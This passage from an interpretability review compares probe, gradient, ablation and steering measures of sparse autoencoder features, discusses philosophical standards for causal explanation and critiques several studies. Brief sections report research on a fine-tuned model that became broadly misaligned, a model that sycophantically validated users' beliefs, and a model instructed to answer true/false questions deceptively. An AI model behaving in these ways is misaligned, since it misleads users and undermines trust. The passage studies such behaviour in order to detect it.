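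These comparisons may somewhat overstate how well the gradient predicts the effects of steering. Guo and colleagues steered in both directions and took half the difference between the two outputs, which cancels quadratic curvature. For example, if the output is x² and x is 1, adding 1 raises the output by 3 and subtracting 1 lowers it by 1. Half the difference between the outputs is 2, which matches the gradient's prediction, but someone who only amplified the feature would see an effect of 3.

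### What the ablation figures measure

The probe's sign agreement of 17% to 35% is worse than guessing, but Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as a disagreement, so the low figure does not mean that probes usually predict the wrong sign. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts no change if the feature is inactive there, even when ablation removes the feature from earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the pairs had a clear gradient estimate and a probe prediction of zero or nearly zero.

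A probe that averages over all the prompt's tokens almost entirely avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues compared two such probes with the gradient estimate of ablation. The signs differed in 16% to 54% of cases, and the probes still exaggerated the effect, typically by a factor of 3 to 18. Leaving out earlier tokens therefore explains many of the wrong signs but not all of the disagreement.

The gradient also appears to predict the size of an effect less well than its sign. Its correlation with the real ablation effects was only about 0.6 in the Gemma models, compared with 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, its average error was 0.082 standard deviations of the log-probability, compared with 0.196 for the probe. This is clearly better than the probe, but not accurate enough to replace exact ablation when the size of the effect matters.

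### Choosing different features

These gaps change which features a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues checked which rankings put the feature with the largest steering response first in 28 combinations of model and task. For steps of one standard deviation of the feature's score, the gradient ranking did so in all 28, the FDFI ranking in 4 and the probe coefficient ranking in 2. Random choice would do so in about 3. The gradient ranking put the right feature first in 16 combinations at the feature's maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum.

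They then selected up to ten features per task on some prompts and removed them together on others. In all 28 combinations, sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient. Removing the sets chosen by gradient changed the log-probability by 0.31 to 2.17 standard deviations, depending on the model, while removing those chosen by probe coefficient changed it by at most 0.03.

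The comparison favours gradients in one respect. The gradient rule chose the set with the largest predicted total effect, so its features push the output in the same direction. The other rules ignore direction, so features in their sets can cancel each other out. The result is good evidence for choosing sets by gradient, but it makes individual features chosen by the other rules look weaker than they are.

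The advantage over FDFI was also uncertain. The gradient-selected sets did better in 23 of 28 combinations, but the interval for the average difference included zero once it allowed for the choice of tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had the larger average effect.

### A probe for truth

A probe can accurately detect a property from features that have little influence on the model's answer. Tiwari and colleagues studied this by giving Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructing it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways, by how closely each decoder direction aligns with the weights of an existing truth probe and by the average absolute slope of the answer's logit difference.

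The two rankings shared 22 of their top 200 features. Chance would give about two, so the rankings are related, but most of each ranking's top 200 are missing from the other's.

Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13.0% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for 16 random features. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's own reading. Every edited output was still a valid "True" or "False".

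When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller (12.2% versus 8.5%). The random sets are also a weak control, because the researchers matched them only on the number of features, and most randomly chosen features are probably inactive on any given statement.

A third method chose features by considering both their alignment and their activation. Its 16 features flipped 17.6% of the answers, more than the 16 shared features did, even though the method uses no gradient of the answer. Much of the failure of the probe's ranking therefore seems to come from ignoring how active each feature is.

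### OpenAI's latent attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used gradients to find features behind unwanted behaviour. For a prompt and one completion, they estimate how much the loss on that completion would rise if the activation's component along a feature's direction returned to its average:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the loss. Suppose a completion's loss has a slope of −0.5 along d, and the activation's component along d is 3, compared with an average of 1. Then δ = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so moving the component back to its average would raise the loss by about 1 and make the completion less likely.

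A feature's score is its average δ over the prompt tokens for a completion with the behaviour, minus the same average for a completion without it. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on those tokens are the same and only the gradients differ. A feature scores high if it is unusually strong in the prompt and favours the completion with the behaviour over the one without it.

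This formula leaves out the SAE's encoder. A model activation can have a large component along a feature's direction even when the encoder gives that feature a value of zero, for instance because a neighbouring feature is active. The score therefore describes the direction and does not quite estimate the effect of zeroing the feature.

The first case study used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become misaligned more broadly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions. The second case study used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have. In each case they compared the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution to the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one.

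Every selected feature was tested by steering. Suppressing a causally relevant feature in the misaligned model should reduce the bad behaviour, and amplifying it in the aligned model should produce that behaviour. In both tests, more of the features chosen by attribution than by the other ranking changed the behaviour in the expected direction, and their average effect was larger. Some of this advantage may come from attribution's use of labelled examples of the bad behaviour, since the other ranking used only a difference between two models.

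The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" feature, ranked first in both case studies. The logit lens links it to words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on heated political commentary. It also had the strongest steering effect of all the features tested, with reported increases of 53% in misalignment and 40% in undesirable validation.

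Steering shows that this feature can produce both behaviours, but not that it produced the original bad completions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the plain gradient for finding features to steer with, so ranking features by gradient alone might do better than attribution on their steering test. A direct test of attribution would be to return each feature to its average level in the misaligned model and measure how much less likely the bad completions become.

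### Features that separate texts but don't steer

SAEScientist-Bench tests whether features that AI agents choose from activations alone can also steer the model. Each of the 20 tasks specifies a concept, such as Portuguese, earnings reports or cats, and one of two layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes test texts, sees which of the layer's 131,072 features are active on them, and submits one feature.

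Tan and colleagues score selectivity by how reliably the feature is more active on texts with the concept than on other texts, some of them designed to be confusing. Scores run from 0 (no better than chance) to 100 (perfect separation). For steering, a language model rates how strongly the concept appears in the output from 0 to 4. The steering score is the improvement in this rating over the better of two baselines, no steering and steering with a random direction of equal length, as a percentage of the full scale.

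The best agent averaged 92.91 for selectivity, close to the 98.92 for reference features chosen by experts. The best steering average, from a different agent, was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the reference features. The agents could not test steering during their search, so their steering scores measure how well features selected by activation work for steering. The two scales are not comparable point for point, because even the reference features scored far lower on steering.

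On the Portuguese task, a feature's prominence was a poor guide to its usefulness for steering. One agent's feature separated the texts perfectly, as the experts' feature did, but it was much less active. On average it ranked about 643rd in the dictionary on Portuguese texts, while the experts' feature ranked 13th. The agent's feature still steered slightly better, scoring 88.75 against 85.00.

Selectivity agreed better with steering in the same task. Another agent submitted a feature that had been more active on an English sentence than on its Portuguese counterpart. It scored 41.7 for selectivity and 0 for steering. Three other agents' features also failed to steer and were inactive on some ordinary Portuguese sentences. Many of the features that failed to steer in this task were therefore also poor detectors. Correlating selectivity with steering scores across all 124 combinations of task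 and feature that the benchmark steered would show how often a good detector fails to steer.

The steering score also does not measure whether the text remains usable. For property listings, one agent chose a less selective feature than its rivals and got a higher steering score, but 52.5% of the outputs were broken, up from 32.5%.

### Different questions and estimation errors

Two measures can disagree because one is a poor estimate of the other, or because they measure different things. If one is a poor estimate, both concern the same edit, inputs and output metric, and a more accurate calculation would make them agree. Measures of different things can disagree even when both are exactly right.

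The gradient's errors in estimating the effects of ablation and strong steering come from curvature along the path of the edit. Smaller edits or more steps reduce these errors. Guo and colleagues confirmed this for groups of features by scaling the ablation down. The error shrank roughly with the square of the edit's size in all four models.

Adding up estimates for individual features to predict the effect of removing a group introduces another error. Zhang and Wang point out that joint edits add an interaction term for every pair of components, which separate estimates leave out. In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about Italy's most widely spoken language. The summed gradients predicted that removing either of two sets of ten features would raise the log-probability of "Italian", by 0.18 and 0.32 standard deviations, but the removals lowered it by 0.14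 and 0.07. The researchers also removed two features individually on the same prompt, and the estimates for those were close to the real effects.

When activation and intervention measures give different results, it is mostly because they measure different things. A feature that separates Portuguese text from other text may be an excellent detector even if steering with it does nothing. Input and output scores also measure different things, as do steering and ablation when the feature is inactive in the text.

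Probe coefficients can have both problems. With few prompts, the coefficient is noisy, and more data would reduce that error. The three terms in the theorem would remain even with unlimited data, because the coefficient describes how the output varies across natural inputs, while the gradient describes the response to an edit. When H = (X, X), a probe fitted to a million examples would still give a coefficient of 1, although changing the first entry alone would have no effect. The coefficient is wrong only if someone uses it to predict the effect of that edit.

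When two measures disagree, a researcher can first try a smaller edit. If the relative difference shrinks, curvature probably caused the disagreement. If it stays the same, the next step is to check whether the measures use the same tokens, inputs and output metric, and whether one describes natural variation while the other describes an intervention.

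## Which features explain the output and which only describe the activations?

A feature that describes the activations well may or may not explain an output, depending on what an explanation must provide. Philosophers of science have proposed standards for explanations, and researchers can test features against these standards in experiments.

### What an explanation requires

In *Research Interests*, the philosopher James Woodward describes his approach as clarifying causal and explanatory claims by connecting them with hypothetical experiments. On this view, a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome. A barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because moving the needle by hand wouldn't cause a storm. According to a review of his 2003 book *Making Things Happen* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Woodward holds that the possibility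 of intervention is essential to both causation and explanation.

To measure a feature's causal effect, an intervention must change the output metric only through that feature's activation. The intervention is an edit along the feature's decoder direction. An experiment that also drops the reconstruction error fails this requirement. Overlapping decoder directions make the requirement hard to meet exactly. Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0) and activation 3, and feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing A subtracts (3, 0) from the activation vector, which also lowers the vector's component along B's direction by 1.8. A later neuron that reads this component will respond as if B had weakened.

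Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) sets a standard for what counts as a component of a mechanism. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes it as two conditions. The component must be part of the mechanism, and the two must be mutually manipulable, meaning that an ideal intervention on either one can change the other. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* uses a car as an example, where the engine and accelerator are components of the mechanism that explains why the car speeds up. The mud-flaps are parts of the car but not components of that mechanism.

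Ablating or amplifying a feature tests whether changing the part changes the behaviour. Craver's standard also requires a test in the other direction, in which a researcher changes the model's behaviour and checks whether the feature's activation changes. For example, she could change "favorite color" to "favourite colour" in a letter, so that the model switches from "ize" to "ise", and see whether the British-spelling feature becomes active. Activation data therefore supply half of the evidence that the standard requires.

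The standard also excludes some features that pass an ablation test. A feature with constant activation can be necessary for every output, but it doesn't explain why the model uses one spelling rather than another, because its activation is the same in both cases. Similarly, a computer needs power to add, but its power supply doesn't explain why the sum is 4 and not 5.

Requiring a feature to be part of the model does little to identify which features explain the output, because every direction in the residual stream, including a random one, is equally a part of the model. We therefore have to use the manipulations to distinguish features that contribute to the output from those that don't.

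Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that mutual manipulation is impossible because nobody can intervene on a whole independently of its parts. Craver and colleagues defended the approach in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021) with a new version called Matched Interlevel Experiments. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini consider the criticism of the original version decisive but acknowledge that the new one is gaining support.

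Work on language models can partly avoid this dispute. The researcher changes the prompt, which isn't part of the mechanism, and the feature lies between the prompt and the output. But a new prompt changes many features, and some of them will be by-products. A feature's response to the prompt is therefore good evidence only if editing the feature also changes the output on the same prompts.

### The case for description

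A description can be valuable without identifying causes. The periodic table organized the known elements and predicted new ones decades before anyone knew what produced the pattern. An SAE could similarly reduce millions of activation vectors to a manageable set of recurring patterns.

Describing activations with SAE features can save a lot of space. At 8 bits per number, an activation vector with 2,304 entries takes 18,432 bits. If an SAE with 65,536 features describes it using 80 active features, listing them takes 1,920 bits, with 16 bits to identify each feature and 8 for its strength. Storing the decoder directions takes a further 1.2 billion bits once, so the dictionary saves space overall only after about 73,000 tokens. This calculation ignores reconstruction error and does not depend on the model's output.

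A description of the activations shows, for example, what two texts have in common inside the model or whether a topic has come up. Someone who wants to detect Portuguese text can use a Portuguese feature without knowing whether the model uses it. The description also helps researchers choose which features to test for an effect on the output.

Reconstructing activations well is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same number of features on them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions they recovered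 were almost all among the most common. If a model used a rare direction to produce its answer, SAEs like these would probably miss it and still reconstruct the activations fairly well.

### Five questions and four profiles

Together, the two standards and the case for description suggest five questions to ask about a feature:

1. Does the label predict activation? The researcher uses the label to predict where the feature is active in new texts.
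2. Does ablation change the output? She sets the feature to zero where it is active and keeps the reconstruction error.
3. Does amplification change the output as the label predicts? She raises the activation, within its natural range, in texts where the feature is inactive.
4. Is the effect specific? She measures outputs that the label gives no reason to expect to change.
5. Does the effect hold up? She repeats the tests on other kinds of text and compares the results with those for features of similar frequency and strength.

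The features in the table are invented to illustrate four common results. The metric is the logit of "ise" minus the logit of "ize", and matched controls change it by at most 0.1.

| Label | Activation predicted correctly (chance is 50%) | Effect of ablation | Effect of amplification | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 96% | −1.5 | +1.4 | Label and effect agree |
| Polite closings | 93% | −1.2 | +1.1 | Effect without a matching label |
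| Sender lives in Britain | 97% | +0.01 | +0.03 | Label without effect |
| Various nouns | 54% | −0.02 | +0.01 | Neither |

The British-spelling feature helps to explain the choice of "ise", provided that its effect is specific and holds up in other letters.

The feature for polite closings also helps to explain the spelling, even though its label doesn't mention spelling. The label may be wrong, or it may describe only what activates the feature, as a label could for the real feature that is active on business competition but promotes words about war. The researcher should keep the causal claim and look for a better description, for instance in the tokens the feature promotes.

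The feature for British senders describes the activations but has no detectable effect on this choice. It might still help find letters from Britain. But an accurate label isn't strong evidence that training found something special. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder weights of SAEs at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder. For about 30% of the features tested, a language model could still use a written description to predict activation with more than 70% accuracy.

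The last feature has neither a useful label nor a detectable effect. It may be an accident of training, or it may matter in texts that the researcher didn't try.

These profiles don't cover every combination. If amplification changes the spelling but ablation doesn't, the direction can produce the effect, though the model may not normally use it. If ablation has no effect because a backup feature takes over, the feature should be classified as "undecided" rather than "description only".

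### A five-stage test on GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a similar five-stage procedure: stating in advance what would count as success, extracting features, testing them by intervention, checking robustness, and evaluating them in use. Munigety applied it to GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, using an SAE with 1,024 features on layer 9 activations at the final token.

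For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated, wrong name. Removing one of the ten most selective features modestly lowered the logit difference on prompts where its name was the answer, by an average of 0.67, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Without any removal, the difference averaged about 3.7.

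Removing 15 selective features together left the model right on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways and that most features in real models are partial contributors of this kind, but the joint removal hardly tests redundancy. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, and each prompt has only one right answer, so removing all ten usually removes at most one strongly active feature per prompt. If each lowers the logit difference by 0.67 on a sixteenth of the prompts, adding up the single removals gives an expected average drop of 0.42, close to the measured 0.39.

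Munigety also reports that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only ten features and the measured effects weren't stable. Removing the feature for "Sid" lowered the logit difference by 0.34 in this analysis but by 0.85 in the baseline for a later test. Contrary to this trend, the least selective feature, for "Dan", had one of the smaller effects, at 0.41.

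In the robustness stage, Munigety reworded the prompts to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The features were still strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A key attention head still had nearly the same effect as before. The features' labels therefore generalized to the new wording better than their effects did, and a researcher who checked only the activations would have missed the difference.

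Used as a detector, each of the ten features perfectly separated prompts where its name was the answer from prompts that didn't contain the name, but searching the prompt for the name would work equally well. Using assumed costs and error rates, Munigety estimates that a monitor built from such features could cut the cost of errors in a customer-service system by 99.1%. The tests don't show that the features detect a model's mistakes, and GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt in the test batch.

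The study also shows how much describing the activations can differ from explaining the task. The whole SAE explained 99.7% of the variance, while the 15 name features explained 30.7%. The ten strongest features on each prompt explained 84%. Removing those ten features as well would show whether the features that matter most for reconstruction also matter most for the answer, but Munigety doesn't report this test.

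### Do larger dictionaries find more causes?

Some of the features that a larger SAE adds may affect the output, and others may only describe the activations in finer detail. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) tried to measure this split.

They define the causal dimensionality of a layer as roughly the number of independent directions in the activation that affect the output. Let J be the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every entry of the activation vector, and let

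M = E[JᵀJ],

where E is the average over texts. The eigenvalues of M measure how strongly the logits respond to small changes along a set of perpendicular directions. If p_i is each eigenvalue's share of their total, the causal dimensionality is

κ = exp(−sum of p_i ln p_i).

κ is 2 if the logits respond equally to two directions and to no others, and 1.38 if one of the two accounts for 90% of the response.

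Calculating M exactly takes too much compute, so Sarkar and Deka estimated κ by counting features in SAEs of increasing size. All the SAEs came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and had about the same number of active features per token. Representational capacity is the number of features active on more than one token in 10,000, and causal capacity is the number whose average absolute attribution score exceeds a fixed threshold.

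| | Smallest SAE | Largest SAE | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64-fold |
| Representational capacity | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6-fold |
| Causal capacity | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35-fold |

Sarkar and Deka conclude that larger dictionaries add many more descriptive features than causal ones. The counts fit this conclusion, but they have other possible explanations.

The starting count of 328 follows from the threshold, which Sarkar and Deka set so that 2% of the smallest SAE's 16,384 features would pass. For the same reason, their finding of exactly 328 causal features in the larger Gemma-2-9B doesn't show that the two models have equal causal capacity.

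The gap between the two kinds of capacity also depends on the threshold. At a tenth of the original threshold, the causal count grew 21.4-fold, faster than the number of active features. At three times the original threshold, it grew 3.1-fold. Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance that growth should stay below tenfold for at least four of five thresholds. It stayed below tenfold for only three, and they report the test as a failure. When they didn't match the SAEs on the number of active features, the causal count reached 28,801, almost 88 times the starting value.

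Feature splitting could produce slow growth even if the model used every feature. Suppose a feature is active in 8% of texts and has a score of 1 in each, so its average over all texts is 0.08. With a threshold of 0.05, it counts as causal. A larger SAE might split it into four features, each active in 2% of texts with a score of 1 in those texts. Each would average 0.02, so none would count, although the model uses the same information. Averaging only over texts where a feature is active would avoid this problem.

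The attribution scores also don't match ablation well. In a sample of 1,000 features, their rank correlation with exact activation patching was 0.84. But Sarkar and Deka report correlations of 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, and the mean-ablation correlation was not clearly different from zero. The features above the threshold may therefore not be the ones whose removal affects the output most.

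The estimate of κ is very uncertain. The fitted value is 1,990, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130, even though κ can't exceed 2,304, the number of dimensions in the activation vector. The causal count also depends on the SAE's encoder. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one in the same language model made nearly every feature active and raised the count from 328 to 3,040. The study is therefore better evidence about how attribution scores are spread over SAE features than about a fixed property of the model.

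### Dictionaries with known answers

Another way to judge an SAE is to compare it with a dictionary built from variables the model is known to use. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) makes this comparison for the same name task in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had shown that the model tracks both names and which one comes first.

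Each supervised feature is a difference between two averages. The feature for "Mary" as the answer is the average activation on prompts where Mary is the answer, minus the average on all prompts. Subtracting the John feature and adding the Mary feature is meant to change the answer from John to Mary. The test is whether the model then predicts the same next token as it does when the real activation from a matching prompt about Mary is inserted.

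The SAE edit was equally small, removing one feature and adding another. One version picks the two features that bring the activation closest to the real activation for the new prompt, regardless of their labels. The other picks the features whose activity best matches the old and new names. The first version tests whether the dictionary contains useful directions, and the second tests whether the labels help find them.

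Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised features. Two newer types, gated and TopK, were competitive, especially when features were chosen without using the labels. Some useful directions therefore didn't match the labels, much like the invented feature for polite closings. These competitive SAEs were trained on the name task itself. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task.

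Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this check, an SAE could succeed by having one feature for every combination of names and positions. Swapping two such features would change the answer, but it would replace everything at once, so it wouldn't show that the SAE had separated the variables. The method needs a task whose variables researchers already know, so it can't easily cover open-ended text.

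### Dictionaries with random parts

If a random dictionary does as well as a trained SAE on a causal test, passing the test is poor evidence that training found meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B, using the RAVEL task of changing a city's country. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs.

| SAE | What training can change | Editing score |
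|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions stay within a cosine of 0.8 of random starting directions | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions stay random | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights stay random | 0.63 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on causal editing, 0.73 against 0.72, but this is true only of the soft-frozen decoder. The gap between the other two baselines and the trained SAE is larger than it looks, because the score averages success at changing the country with success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since it would leave the other facts alone. The frozen decoder scored 0.07 to 0.12 above that, and the trained SAE 0.22 to 0.24 above it.

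The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn a random direction a long way towards a useful one while staying within the 0.8 limit.

Makelov and colleagues also ran a frozen-decoder control, and it did significantly worse than their trained SAEs. Their edits changed only two features. Korznikov and colleagues trained a mask to choose which of 73,728 features to change, and many random directions can together produce a useful edit even if no single one is useful. Both studies found that trained directions work better than fully random ones.

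Korznikov and colleagues are right that a good editing score doesn't establish that the individual features are meaningful. A stricter comparison would limit the mask to one or two features for every dictionary. For the five questions above, a feature from a frozen-decoder SAE would also be a useful control, because it goes through the same labelling and selection as the trained feature.

### Where the sorting can go wrong

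A feature that has no effect on one output may affect another. Sarkar and Deka looked for the 56 features that Marks and colleagues had identified as important for verb agreement in Pythia-70M. On prompts about verb agreement, the 5% of features with the highest attribution scores included 55 of the 56. On general text, the high-scoring features included only about 4% of the 56. Someone who tested these features only on general text would have classified most of them as descriptive.

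A researcher is less likely to miss a feature's effect if she ablates the feature and measures the change in all next-token probabilities, at the edited token and at later ones, instead of following only two tokens. If nothing changes, the ablation has no effect on next-token probabilities in the texts she tested, but it could still have one in other texts.

A feature can also be causally relevant through its effects on later features, even if the model's answer stays the same. *Manipulationist New Mechanism* argues that scientists often confirm the parts of a mechanism through experiments within a single level, and that accounts based on whole behaviours overlook these experiments. Measuring one feature's effect on another is an experiment of this kind.

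The threshold for counting a feature as causal is a convention. Among Munigety's ten name features, all have effects of at least 0.3, seven exceed 0.5, and only two exceed 1. A researcher could call all ten causal, or only two, depending on the threshold. Matched controls provide a less arbitrary threshold, but with enough data even a tiny effect will exceed it. Reporting each feature's effect size avoids hiding the choice of threshold behind a label.

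A feature can have a strong, specific effect on the output and still have the wrong label. Munigety labels features by the name of the indirect object, the person who receives something. But in these prompts the indirect object is always the right next word. A feature labelled "Mary is the indirect object" might instead represent "the next word is Mary", and removing it would lower the logit of "Mary" in either case. A prompt such as "Her name is Mary. Everyone calls her" could help distinguish the two labels, because "Mary" is a likely next word but nobody is giving her anything. If the feature is active there and removing it lowers the logit of "Mary" by the usual amount, the simpler label is probably the better one.
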